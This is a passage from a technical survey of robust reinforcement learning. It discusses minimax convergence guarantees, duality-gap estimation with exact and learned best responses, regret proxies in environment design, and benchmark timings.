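The simplest remedy is to average each player's strategies over the run. A player's hindsight regret is the extra return per round that its best fixed option would have earned against the opponent's actual choices. This differs from the regret of a policy in an environment. In any matrix game, the duality gap of the two averages equals the sum of the players' hindsight regrets. In the example, a standard bound for projected gradient steps limits this sum to $1/(hT) + 68h$ after $T$ rounds. With $h = 0.0012$ and 10,000 rounds, the gap is at most 0.17, even though the latest strategies may still be circling. With neural networks, the agent has to store the old networks and draw one at random before each episode, because averaging their weights does not produce a mixture of the original policies.

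Another remedy is to give the adversary much larger steps than the agent, but this doesn't make both players converge in the example. If the adversary's step size is 0.01 and the agent's is 0.0001, the agent's weight on P1 eventually swings about 0.05 to either side of 1/6, while the adversary's weight on E1 swings all the way between 0 and 1. The agent stays close to the robust mixture, but the adversary's latest distribution can be a single environment, so the worst-case distribution has to be read from the adversary's average.

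Regularisation adds a term to the objective that rewards a player for spreading its weight. The usual choice is the entropy

$$H(q) = -\sum_j q_j \log q_j,$$

which is 0 for a single environment and $\log N$ for the uniform distribution over $N$ environments. The adversary now minimises $U - \alpha H(q)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $h = 0.01$, the players spiral inwards once they are near equilibrium, at about 0.3% per step. With a step size above 0.014 they would still spiral outwards. The bonus doesn't move the equilibrium in this case, because the worst-case distribution over E1 and E2 happens to be uniform. When E3 is available again, the bonus gives it a weight of about 0.009, although the true worst case gives it none.

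Optimism changes the step instead of the objective. Each player uses twice its current gradient minus its previous one, in effect predicting that the gradient will change again by the same amount. With $h = 0.01$, the distance from equilibrium halves about every 94 steps. This calculation depends on the simple product form of $U$, which $U$ no longer has when a neural network produces $p$.

### How the adversary's problem limits the proofs

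Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a policy and $L_j(\theta)$ its loss in environment $j$, which may be the negative return or the regret. If the adversary chooses a distribution over a finite list of environments, its objective is

$$\sum_j q_j L_j(\theta).$$

This is linear in $q$ for any policy, so when the policy is fixed, gradient ascent can find the adversary's best distribution without getting stuck in a local optimum. The agent has no such guarantee, because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. Problems of this kind are called nonconvex-concave.

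Lin, Jin and Jordan analyse it in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019). Their method gives the agent much smaller steps than the adversary. The policy then changes so slowly that the adversary stays close to a best response, and each of the agent's steps approximately reduces the worst-case loss

$$\Phi(\theta) = \max_q \sum_j q_j L_j(\theta).$$

They prove that the method finds an $\epsilon$-stationary point of $\Phi$, a point where the slope is smaller than $\epsilon$. The number of gradient evaluations it needs depends on whether the adversary's objective is only concave or strongly concave, meaning that its downward curvature is at least some fixed positive amount. In the following table, $\kappa$ is the ratio of the objective's greatest curvature to that amount.

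| Adversary's objective | Gradients | Evaluations, up to a constant | Extra work for a tenfold smaller $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | exact | $\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$ | × 100 |
| Strongly concave | noisy | $\kappa^3/\epsilon^4$ | × 10,000 |
| Concave | exact | $1/\epsilon^6$ | × 1 million |
| Concave | noisy | $1/\epsilon^8$ | × 100 million |

Because a linear objective is concave but not strongly concave, the worst-case loss $\Phi$ usually has a kink where the worst environment changes. In the running example, the loss is $6|p - 1/6| - 5$, whose slope is 6 or $-6$ arbitrarily close to the optimum, so checking for a small slope would never detect convergence. Convergence proofs instead use the slope of a smoothed version of $\Phi$, the Moreau envelope. If that slope is small, there is a nearby point at which $\Phi$ itself is nearly stationary in a sense that allows for kinks.

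These guarantees don't hold when the adversary is a neural network, because its objective is no longer concave in its parameters. For example, suppose the adversary has a single parameter $\phi$ and sets $q = 1/(1+e^{-\phi})$, while the agent plays P1. At $q = 0.999$ the agent earns 9.99, and the adversary could reduce this to 0 by moving to E2. But the slope in $\phi$ is only $10q(1-q)$, about 0.01, so the adversary appears to have nearly converged when it is almost as far as possible from its best response. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 result that even finding a local equilibrium is computationally hard in the general nonconvex-nonconcave case.

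*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) applies this criticism to PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues in which a neural network designs environments. The PAIRED analysis treats the game as a finite table of deterministic policies and assumes that training has reached equilibrium. In practice, PAIRED trains randomised neural network policies, and no theorem shows that they reach an equilibrium.

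### The minimax-Bayes gradient method

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theory of Lin, Jin and Jordan to regret with a finite list of MDPs. In each round, their algorithm samples some MDPs from the current distribution, then takes a policy gradient step for the agent and a gradient step for the adversary. The adversary's gradient has one component for each MDP, equal to the policy's regret in that MDP. After the adversary's step, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest valid probability distribution.

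In the running example, suppose the adversary starts from the uniform distribution and the agent plays P2, whose regrets are 6, 0 and 0. A step of size 0.01 adds 0.06 to the weight of E1. The weights then sum to 1.06, so subtracting 0.02 from each gives the new distribution, about $(0.373, 0.313, 0.313)$.

The proof requires a fixed number of steps $T$ and a policy with separate parameters for every history, which a softmax turns into action probabilities. In the five-step problem with two states and two actions, that means 682 parameters. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the objective is smooth enough for the theorem to apply. If the gradients have little noise, the largest term in their bound on the number of rounds is proportional to

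$$\frac{|A|^3\, T^{10}}{\epsilon^6},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. In the five-step problem with $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about $8 \times 10^{13}$ before the remaining constants. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by 1,024. Noisier gradients add up to another factor of $1/\epsilon^2$.

The algorithm returns the policy and distribution from a randomly chosen round. A random choice is enough because the theorem bounds the average stationarity over the run. However, the bound concerns only $\Phi$, which depends on the policy alone, so it doesn't show that the distribution from that round is close to a worst case. The earlier example with unequal steps shows how far off the distribution can be.

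Kleine Buening and colleagues also run the method on an infinite family of MDPs, where the adversary adjusts the parameters of Dirichlet distributions. The expected regret is still linear in the distribution, but not in those parameters. They state that no guarantee exists for this case.

### An entropy bonus for environment design

Monette and colleagues work in unsupervised environment design, where an algorithm chooses the environments, or "levels", on which an agent trains. Their adversary chooses a distribution over a fixed list of $N$ levels. To make its objective strongly concave, they add the entropy bonus:

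$$\min_\theta \max_q \; \sum_j q_j L_j(\theta) + \alpha H(q).$$

For a fixed policy, the adversary's best distribution is then the softmax of the losses, with $\alpha$ as the temperature. This distribution is unique and changes smoothly with the policy, so the worst-case objective no longer has kinks.

The bonus also changes the problem, raising the adversary's optimal value by at most $\alpha \log N$, because entropy lies between 0 and $\log N$. With 1,000 environments and $\alpha = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.35, which is large if losses range from 0 to 1. The average loss under the adversary's distribution can also fall short of the true worst case by up to 0.35. If one environment has a loss of 1 and the other 999 have a loss of 0.7, the adversary puts only 29% of its weight on the worst environment, and the average loss under its distribution is about 0.79.

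The proof also needs a limit on how sharply the objective can curve. The curvature of the entropy in $q_j$ is $1/q_j$, which is unbounded as a weight approaches 0. Monette and colleagues therefore require every level to have a weight of at least some small $\xi$, a restriction that turns the set of distributions into a "truncated simplex". They make a similar assumption about the agent, whose policy must give every action a minimum probability. With these restrictions, their algorithm finds an $\epsilon$-stationary policy in a number of iterations proportional to

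$$\frac{\Delta\,\ell^3}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2} + \frac{2\ell^3}{\alpha\epsilon^4}.$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how far the initial policy is from optimal, and $\ell$ bounds the curvature of the whole objective. One part of $\ell$ comes from the policy network and the episode length, and the other is $\alpha/\xi$.

With 1,000 levels, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\xi = 10^{-5}$, the minimum weights use up only 1% of the total, and the entropy contributes 5,000 to $\ell$. If $\Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first term alone is about $5 \times 10^{15}$. The theorem also requires the adversary's step to be larger than the agent's by a factor of order $(\ell/\alpha)^2$, which is at least $10^{10}$ here. Monette and colleagues use a factor of 100 in most of their experiments.

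The practical version also departs from the theorem in other ways. It trains the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of the simple gradient steps in the proof. It often replaces low-scoring levels with new ones during training, while the theorem assumes a fixed list. On XLand-MiniGrid, one of the three benchmarks, it sets the entropy bonus to zero, which removes the strong concavity.

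Some versions also score levels by "learnability", which is highest where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The adversary then no longer maximises the loss that the agent minimises, so the game is not zero-sum and the theorem does not apply. The practical version's better test scores on two of the three benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about the algorithm in the proof.

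### Nearly stationary is not nearly robust

The theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the run is nearly stationary. It doesn't identify that policy, and it gives no guarantee for the last one, which a user would normally keep. Once a nearly stationary policy is found, strong concavity makes the adversary's best response easy to compute. Monette and colleagues call the resulting pair an approximate first-order Nash equilibrium. Neither player can gain much from a small move along its gradient, though either might still gain a great deal from a large move.

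In the running example, a policy can be nearly stationary and still have a large duality gap. Suppose the agent sets its weight on P1 through a softmax, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and has reached $p = 0.999$. The adversary's best response is E2, where the agent earns 0.006. The slope of the worst-case return in $\theta$ is $-6p(1-p) \approx -0.006$, so the policy is $\epsilon$-stationary for $\epsilon = 0.01$. But the agent could earn 6 against E2 by switching to P2, so the duality gap is 5.99.

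Gradient descent would eventually leave this flat region, but the theorem allows the user to stop there. In a larger network, training may instead end at a local optimum or a saddle point, where the slope is exactly zero. Monette and colleagues say their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, but they prove only stationarity, which saddle points also satisfy.

### No-regret dynamics

No-regret methods bound the duality gap because they control each player's hindsight regret. In 2014, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis used one such method, weighted majority, to look for worst-case distributions. Weighted majority is a form of the multiplicative weights method in *Online Double Oracle*, applied to a full list of $N$ policies. In each round, nature sees the agent's mixture of policies and chooses the distribution over environments that is worst for that mixture. The agent then multiplies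 each policy's weight by $1 + \eta r$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate and $r$ is that policy's return.

Suppose we divide the returns in the running example by 10 and use a learning rate of 0.1. With equal weights, nature chooses E2, where the policies earn 0, 0.6 and 0.3. The new weights are 1, 1.06 and 1.03, so the agent shifts slightly towards P2.

If returns lie between $-1$ and 1 and the algorithm can compute them exactly, the agent's total hindsight regret after $K$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{K \log N}$. Nature's hindsight regret is never positive, because it responds optimally in every round. The gap between the agent's average mixture and nature's average distribution is therefore at most

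$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{K}}.$$

The average of nature's choices is thus an approximate worst-case distribution, even if nature chose only one environment in each round. For the five-step problem, which has $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, about 860,000 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.01. This bound is far better than the general one for fictitious play, but the method has to update about 2.1 billion weights in each round.

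Estimating returns by simulation adds an error term to the bound. For an infinite set of environments, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis suggest a grid. If every environment has transition probabilities and rewards within $\epsilon$ of some grid point, the error from the grid is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 0.1 for $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. They conclude that this approach seems feasible for small problems but that no useful procedure appears to exist for larger ones.

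In *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha and Lee, 2023), the agent uses follow the perturbed leader, which avoids keeping a weight for each policy. In each round, the agent adds a random term to the total return against all the dynamics chosen so far, and looks for the policy that maximizes the sum. The random term stops the agent from changing its policy too abruptly. The adversary then sees the policy and chooses the worst dynamics for it.

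The return need not be concave in the policy's parameters or convex in the adversary's. But if the agent draws at random from its past policies, and the adversary from its past choices of dynamics, the expected return is linear in each player's probabilities. The duality gap of these two mixtures is again the sum of the hindsight regrets, provided that best responses come from the same class of policies and dynamics. Guha and Lee prove that the agent's part of this sum falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, plus the optimisation errors within each round. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the whole series of policies, not to any single one.

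Those optimisation errors are hard to keep small, because each round requires a nearly global optimum. Guha and Lee rely on gradient dominance, which means that the shortfall from the optimum is at most a constant times the largest first-order improvement available, so any stationary point is a global optimum. In one fixed MDP, this property holds for memoryless policies written as a table of action probabilities, if episodes can start in every state. The constant can be large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is at least 1,000 if a state accounts for 10% of an optimal policy's visits but only 0.1% of starts.

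The total return against all past dynamics does not always have the same property, although Guha and Lee claim that it does. For example, suppose a robot turns left or right at each of two doors. In the first environment it earns 1 for turning left twice, in the second it earns 2 for turning right twice, and every other path earns 0. If the adversary has chosen each environment once, always turning left earns a total of 1 and always turning right earns 2. But starting from "always left", slightly raising the probability of turning right at either door lowers the total, so a gradient method stays at 1. The same happens if 10% of episodes start at the second door, which gives both doors some starting probability.

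The proof that regret bounds the gap still holds, but achieving the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate requires a better optimiser than projected gradient ascent. The adversary's search is similarly limited, because finding the worst environment for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

Guha and Lee also study an optimistic version, in which the agent assumes that the next dynamics will resemble the last. It improves the bound by a constant factor if the dynamics change the return in a regular enough way, which they say is hard to show in general.

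### Gradient steps with a worst-case oracle

Robust policy gradient also gives the adversary a full best response, but the agent takes only one gradient step before the adversary responds again. Liu and colleagues analyze this approach when the adversary controls another agent in the same environment. They prove that, with an exact oracle for the adversary, the average worst-case return of the attacked agent's policies comes within $\delta$ of the best possible after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta^2$. The number of rounds is also polynomial in the size of the problem and in a coefficient that grows when important states are hard to reach.

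They also replace the oracle with gradient steps for the attacker. The proof then uses step sizes proportional to $\delta^4$ for the attacker and $\delta^8$ for the victim, so at $\delta = 0.1$ the attacker's step size is 10,000 times the victim's, up to constants.

The result is global because the attacker observes and acts at every state. Against a fixed victim, it faces an ordinary MDP in which gradient dominance holds, and the same is true of the victim against a fixed attacker. The proof covers only tabular policies, not neural networks. Its guarantee also applies only to the victim's policy. Liu and colleagues note that the attacker's policy can still be exploitable when the victim is as robust as possible, so a user who needs the worst-case distribution has to compute it separately.

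*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that, under uncertain dynamics, robust policy gradient reaches a global solution within about $1/\epsilon^4$ iterations for any uncertainty set. The method needs an oracle for the worst dynamics, and the oracle's error must shrink from one iteration to the next. It considers only memoryless policies, so the global solution is the best memoryless policy, which can guarantee much less than a policy with memory.

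Kumar and colleagues propose a way to implement the oracle when the adversary has a single budget for changing the transition probabilities of the whole MDP. Once the adversary has divided this budget among the state-action pairs, the problem is rectangular, and two vectors describe the worst dynamics. One specifies how much of the budget each pair receives, and the other specifies how to shift probability between next states. The adversary therefore searches over these two vectors instead of a full table of transition probabilities. Kumar and colleagues argue that the general hardness proof does not apply to uncertainty sets of this kind.

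Most of these results assume bounded returns, so they do not cover linear-quadratic control problems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. In these problems, a poor policy can make the state grow without limit and the cost infinite. Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar found in 2020 that adversarial training can become unstable in such systems.

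A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The next state is $x + u + w$, where $u$ is the agent's action and $w$ the adversary's, and the cost of each step is $x^2 + u^2 - 3w^2$. The last term penalizes the adversary for large actions. If the agent first trains without an adversary, its best policy is $u = -0.618x$. The adversary can then cancel the agent's action by choosing $w = 0.618x$. The state stays constant and each step adds about $0.24x^2$ to the total cost, so the total is infinite and there is no gradient for updating the agent's policy. If the agent instead starts with $u = -x$, the adversary's best response is $w = 0$, and the total cost from $x = 1$ is 2.

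## How convergence is checked

Convergence proofs describe how a solver behaves over many rounds with oracles of known accuracy, but a practitioner usually has to judge how far the result of one finished run is from equilibrium without knowing how accurate the oracles were. The duality gap measures this distance, and computing it exactly requires exact best responses. Other checks estimate the gap or replace it with a quantity that is easier to compute.

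### The gap from exact best responses

If the game is small enough, dynamic programming can find each player's exact best response by working backwards from the last step. *NashDreamer* (2026) does this for policies produced by a neural network. It queries the network at every decision point, records the action probabilities, and computes each player's best response over the full game tree. It trains the policies in a learned model of the game but evaluates them in the true game, so their weaknesses show up even if the model is flawed.

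Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, 2025) released programs that compute the exact gap for five games with millions of decision points, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. They warn against relying on very small games because a solver succeeds in them by learning precise probabilities for a few situations that keep recurring, while in a large game it has to play well in many situations it has never encountered.

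Published exploitability figures are not always comparable because papers define the term differently. The duality gap, or NashConv, is the sum of what each of the two players could gain by switching strategies. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half this sum, while *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) uses the term for the whole sum.

A best response must also use only what the player can observe. The agent doesn't see which environment the adversary drew. An oracle that did see it would earn 10 in E1 and 6 in E2, an average of 8 against the worst-case distribution $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. The computed gap for the exact solution of the running example would then be 3 instead of 0.

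### Weak oracles make the gap look small

Most oracle errors make the estimated gap too small. The gap is the best performance a policy could achieve against the adversary's distribution, minus the agent's guaranteed performance. A weak agent oracle misses good policies, so it underestimates the first quantity. A weak adversary oracle misses bad environments, so it overestimates the second.

The table below compares the exact solution of the running example with the two false equilibria described earlier, which double oracle can reach when one oracle has a permanent blind spot.

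| Blind spot | Final pair | Best return against the adversary, measured (true) | Agent's guarantee, measured (true) | Gap, measured (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/6, 5/6, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 5 (5) | 5 (5) | 0 (0) |
| Agent oracle never finds P1 | P2 and E1 | 4 (10) | 4 (4) | 0 (6) |
| Adversary oracle never finds E2 | P1 and E3 | 7 (7) | 7 (0) | 0 (7) |

The measured gap is zero in every row, so a user would conclude that the value of the game is exactly 4 in one case and 7 in another, when it is 5. Without E2, any mixture with at least half its weight on P1 also appears to guarantee 7, but it actually guarantees at most 3.

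A measured gap can be negative. Suppose the agent mixes P1 and P2 equally and the adversary's distribution is uniform. The best return against the adversary is 5.67, but an oracle that misses E2 gives a guarantee of 7, so the measured gap is $-1.33$ when the true gap is 2.67. A true gap can't be negative, so a negative measurement proves that an oracle failed. Testing the agent in every environment that already has positive weight would have revealed the error.

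*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a PSRO loop that stops when approximate exploitability is zero or less. If payoffs in the restricted game are exact, a negative value means that at least one newly trained response does worse than the options already on its player's list, which points to too little training rather than convergence.

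A mixed-integer solver can avoid this error because it reports a bound along with its best solution. Suppose it searches for the worst environment for P1 and stops early, having found E3 and proved that no environment gives a return below $-1$. The guarantee then lies between $-1$ and 7. This wide range contains the true guarantee of 0, whereas a learned oracle would have reported 7. If the solver's bounds are used for both players, the estimated gap can be too large but not too small. These bounds cover only the policies and environments that the mixed-integer program can represent.

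### Learned best responses as a measure

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, proposed training an exploiter against a fixed policy when the exact best response is too hard to compute. The exploiter combines a neural network with tree search. It can't see its opponent's hidden cards or dice, so during the search it uses the fixed policy to infer which ones the opponent probably holds. The exploiter's return is a lower bound on what a perfect exploiter would achieve.

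In two small games, the learned exploiter, which uses a neural network, recovered between 86% and 97% of the exact gap. The results varied more in a simplified version of no-limit poker. Against a strategy that always calls, the learned exploiter recovered 69% of the exact value, while a hand-designed poker heuristic recovered 99%. Against random play, the learned exploiter recovered 99% and the heuristic 65%. Taking the better of the two would have recovered at least 98.9% in all three cases that Timbers and colleagues tested.

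Failure to find an exploit may not mean that an agent is robust. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an agent trained for 50,000 batches of data, but not one trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won a game by chance, so it had no reward to learn from. In Go, the exploiter found a flaw in how an agent judged finished positions and used it to beat that agent, which had won every game against two established programs. Finding the exploit took longer when the agent searched more before each move, so the training an exploiter needs also indicates how hard an agent is to exploit.

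Learned exploiters are also slow to compute. In one small poker game, the exact best response took 30 microseconds and the learned one took 150 seconds. Timbers and colleagues see little reason to use the approximation where the exact calculation is feasible.

Testing a policy against strong opponents is no substitute for testing it against an opponent designed to exploit it. Timbers and colleagues found that, against a weak poker agent, a near-equilibrium strategy won only about 30% of what a best response could have won. In the running example, P1 earns 5, the full value of the game, against the worst-case distribution, but it guarantees only 0. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) makes a similar point about Connect Four. To exploit the learned policy, an opponent may first need to steer it into unfamiliar positions, and playing it against a perfect solver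 doesn't test for this.

In later work, Liang and colleagues train new adversaries from scratch against each finished agent, so the agent isn't tested against the adversaries it trained with. They train ten agents for each setting and report the one with median robustness. The median is a reasonable summary of a training method, but for any single agent the strongest adversary determines the result.

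*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains exploiters against saved versions of an agent for liar's poker, a bluffing game. It tests each exploiter over 1,000 rounds at regular intervals and averages the last ten tests to avoid selecting a lucky result. The exploiters' reward falls to about 0.25 units against later versions of the agent. Those versions may have fewer weaknesses, or ones that are harder for this type of exploiter to learn.

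*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reports the highest result from three learning algorithms and labels it a lower bound. It also checks that further training improves none of them by more than 1%. The two weaker algorithms reach at least 94% of the strongest one's result. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could miss the same weakness.

A successful exploiter gives a much clearer result. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an exploiter eventually won more than half its games against the policies of every method tested, including PSRO, so the paper concludes that none of them was close to equilibrium.

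### Cheaper stopping tests

Solvers often stop on a test that takes less computation than independently estimating the gap. Such tests can easily be misleading, as with the earlier pair of P1 and the worst-case distribution $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$, where all of the error is the agent's.

| Check | Result for this pair |
|---|---|
| Exact duality gap | 5 |
| Mixed-integer search for P1's worst environment, run to completion | E2, with a return of 0 |
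| Training curve | flat at 5, the value of the game |
| Slope of the return in the agent's weight on P1 | 0 |
| Slope of the return in the adversary's weight on E1 | 10 |
| Learned search for a better policy | finds none |
| Learned search for a worse environment | E2, unless the oracle misses it |
| Held-out tests in E1 and E3 | 10 and 7 |

Every check that concerns only the agent's possible improvements passes.

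Stopping when neither oracle finds a better response amounts to setting a limit on the measured gap. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule in MIRROR, a method for planning ranger patrols when poachers' behaviour is uncertain. MIRROR stops when the improvement from each learned oracle is at most $\epsilon$. Apart from a one-round lag in the values it compares, the rule requires a measured gap of at most $2\epsilon$. Because the same oracles build the solution and check it, the rule misses any better response that they fail to find.

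Flat training curves are even weaker evidence of convergence. Suppose the players in the running example circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.1, as gradient methods can. Their average return over a full circle is exactly 5, the correct value, so a smoothed training curve stays flat while the gap keeps moving between about 0.2 and 1.17.

The size of the gradient is a better measure of convergence for the adversary than for the agent. With a finite list of environments and no entropy bonus, the return is linear in the adversary's weights, so the gradient predicts the gain from a move exactly, however long the move is. The first-order equilibrium that Monette and colleagues use considers only moves of length at most 1. Two distributions are never more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so if no such move gains the adversary more than $\epsilon$, no move of any length gains it more than $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$.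 No such bound holds for a neural network agent, because a nearly stationary policy can be far from optimal.

Running the agent in held-out environments tests its guarantee directly, but only for those environments. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) object that hand-designed test levels are arbitrary. They instead sample 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and report its success rate on the worst few per cent. The result depends on the random generator, and the sample can miss rare failures. If one level in 100,000 defeats the agent, a sample of 10,000 contains no such level about 90% of the time. The test also does not measure how accurate the adversary's distribution is.

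### Sampling error

The lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every one of 10,000 levels. With ten runs per level, the agent will by chance succeed only five or six times on some levels, and its success rate on the worst 1% will average about 58%. Rutherford and colleagues therefore run the agent again on the levels they selected and report only the new results. In this example, the expected success rate in the new runs is the true 90%.

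Robust strategies are especially prone to this bias because they tend to make several environments equally bad. The robust mixture in the running example has an average return of 5 in both E1 and E2, but a single episode returns 10 or 4 in E1, and 0 or 6 in E2. With 20 episodes in each environment, each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, and the lower of the two averages about 4.7. If 100 environments were tied, the lowest estimate would average about 3.75.

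Weak oracles make the gap look too small, while choosing the best of many policies from noisy return estimates overstates the best return against the adversary and makes the gap look too large. These errors can cancel, so the estimated gap can look plausible even when both are large.

Fresh episodes remove the bias from selection, but the chosen environment may still not be the worst one. A guarantee over a list of environments requires a confidence bound for each of them. If returns are between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 600 episodes are enough to rule out overestimating the return in one environment by more than 0.05, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 environments at once, about 2,000 episodes in each are enough.

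### Why the distribution may not settle

Equilibria are often not unique, as Bighashdel and colleagues note, so two correct runs can return very different distributions. In the earlier example with two specialists and a generalist, a correct run could give the first environment any weight between 1/4 and 3/4.

Uniqueness of the worst-case distribution doesn't help much when other distributions are almost as bad for the agent. In the variant where the generalist earns 0.7501 in the second environment, lowering the first environment's weight from its worst-case value of about 3/4 to 1/4 raises the agent's best return by just 0.00005, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of simulations.

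Comparing distributions between rounds or random seeds is thus a poor test of convergence. It is better to compare the best return a policy can get against each distribution. If two distributions each limit the agent's best return to within 0.1 of the value, so does any weighted average of them, because the best return against that average is at most the same weighted average of the two best returns.

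A user who needs to interpret the weights can calculate the range of values each one could take. When the returns fit in a table, a linear program finds the smallest and largest weight an environment can have while the agent's best return stays within a tolerance of the value. In the running example, with a tolerance of 0.1, the weight on E1 can be between 0.45 and 0.51, the weight on E2 between 0.475 and 0.55, and the weight on E3 at most 0.05. In the specialist example, with a tolerance of only 0.01, the weight on the first environment can be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. If the table leaves out some policies, the program has too few constraints and the ranges can be too wide.

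Even with the entropy bonus that Monette and colleagues use, different runs may end with different policies and therefore with different distributions.

### When regret itself is an estimate

All these checks depend on the solver measuring the right quantity, which is doubtful when the objective is regret. For example, Xu and colleagues' adversary has to search for a damaging environment and for that environment's optimal policy at the same time.

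Methods for environment design usually replace regret with a score based on the agent's experience. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return seen so far on a level and subtracts the agent's estimate of its expected return, averaged over the episode. Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which the agent does better than expected, counting shortfalls as zero.

MaxMC can miss a large regret. An agent that always plays P2 in E1 gets a return of 4 every time, so its score is 0, although P1 would return 10 and the true regret is 6. In random environments, the score can also be too high. If the best option gives a reward of 10 with probability 1/10 and nothing otherwise, an agent that always chooses it has no regret, but its MaxMC score is 9 once it has received the 10.

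Rutherford and colleagues tested both scores on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate. PVL correlated weakly with the learnability score, but it was so noisy that solved levels often scored highly. On solvable levels where the agent either succeeds or fails, regret is roughly the failure rate, so a score that rises with success tends to rank levels in the wrong order. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's poor estimates of its expected return cause these problems.

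Their results support using regret as an objective when it is measured accurately. A version that used the failure rate on levels known to be solvable matched their best method in the single-robot task. When it was not restricted to solvable levels, it performed poorly because it selected impossible ones. Monette and colleagues also obtained their most robust policies on Minigrid, a set of maze tasks, when they had access to true regret.

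*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that PVL and MaxMC both overlook the hardest levels, where the agent rarely does better than expected or gets a high return. The paper's alternative looks for promising states that the agent reached but failed to exploit. Suppose the agent expects a return of 4 at the start and, before earning anything, reaches a state from which its policy would earn 9 on average. In a deterministic environment without discounting, it could reach that state again by repeating its actions, so the best possible return is at least 9 and the regret is at least 5.

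This bound depends on accurate estimates of expected return. If the agent wrongly expects a return of 9 from a dead end, the score is positive even though there is no regret. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved. This removes impossible levels, but also solvable levels that the agent always fails, where regret is highest.

*TRACED* (2025) adds a term to PVL for errors in predicting the next state, and claims a tighter bound on the error of the regret estimate. The proof only gives an upper bound on how much these prediction errors contribute to regret, but the conclusion requires their contribution to equal that bound. If they contribute nothing, the extra term can make an accurate estimate worse.

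*PACE* (2026) scores levels by how much training on them changes the policy, instead of estimating regret. Positive value loss (PVL) remains in use in papers such as *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the best return so far as a stand-in for optimal performance. Such scores may produce good training levels, but they don't measure the duality gap, so a low score is not evidence of small regret.

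### A reporting procedure

A practitioner can combine these checks as follows:

1. Save the exact pair under test. State whether each strategy is an average, a mixture of stored policies or the latest version, and which policies and environments the gap covers.
2. Compute exact best responses where possible. Otherwise, use a solver that reports bounds, and use the bounds instead of its best solutions.
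3. If neither is feasible, train several new adversaries against the agent from scratch, using different algorithms and starting points. Add a random search and every environment found during training. Keep the most damaging result.
4. Train several new agents against the adversary's distribution without showing them which environment they are in. Test all stored policies as well, and keep the best result.
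5. Test the oracles on strategies with known weaknesses, including one that fails only in a rare environment. Report how much of the known gap they recover.
6. Increase the oracles' training budget and report how the measured gap changes. A gap that is still growing is not ready to report.
7. Re-evaluate the selected policies and environments on fresh episodes. Give the number of episodes and the confidence intervals.
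8. Report the best return against the distribution and the agent's worst return separately, along with their difference. Label a gap from learned oracles as a lower bound, subject to sampling error.
9. Repeat the run with several random seeds. Compare the best returns against the resulting distributions, and give ranges for the weights if anyone will interpret them.
10. For regret, explain how the best achievable returns were estimated, and compare the estimates with exact values on environments small enough to solve.

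## Experiments where the exact answer is known

When a problem is small enough to solve exactly, researchers can measure an iterative solver's true error without relying on learned oracles. Several groups have done this for path planning and card games. Their timings need careful reading, because one solver can look better than another if the iterative solver stopped before it converged, if the exact solver ran out of time or memory, or if the two solved different problems, for example with one looking for the best single policy and the other for the best mixture.

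### The robot and the linear program

McMahan and colleagues timed double oracle on their robot problem, using a map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University. They divided the map into cells and let the robot move in 16 directions. A straight step to the next cell cost 1, and a cell in view of a sensor cost an extra 10 to 20, depending on the distance. The robot's oracle was Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, and the adversary's oracle tried every sensor placement. For comparison, they gave the full linear program, with one constraint per cell and direction, to the commercial solver CPLEX.

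| Grid | Sensor placements | Linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
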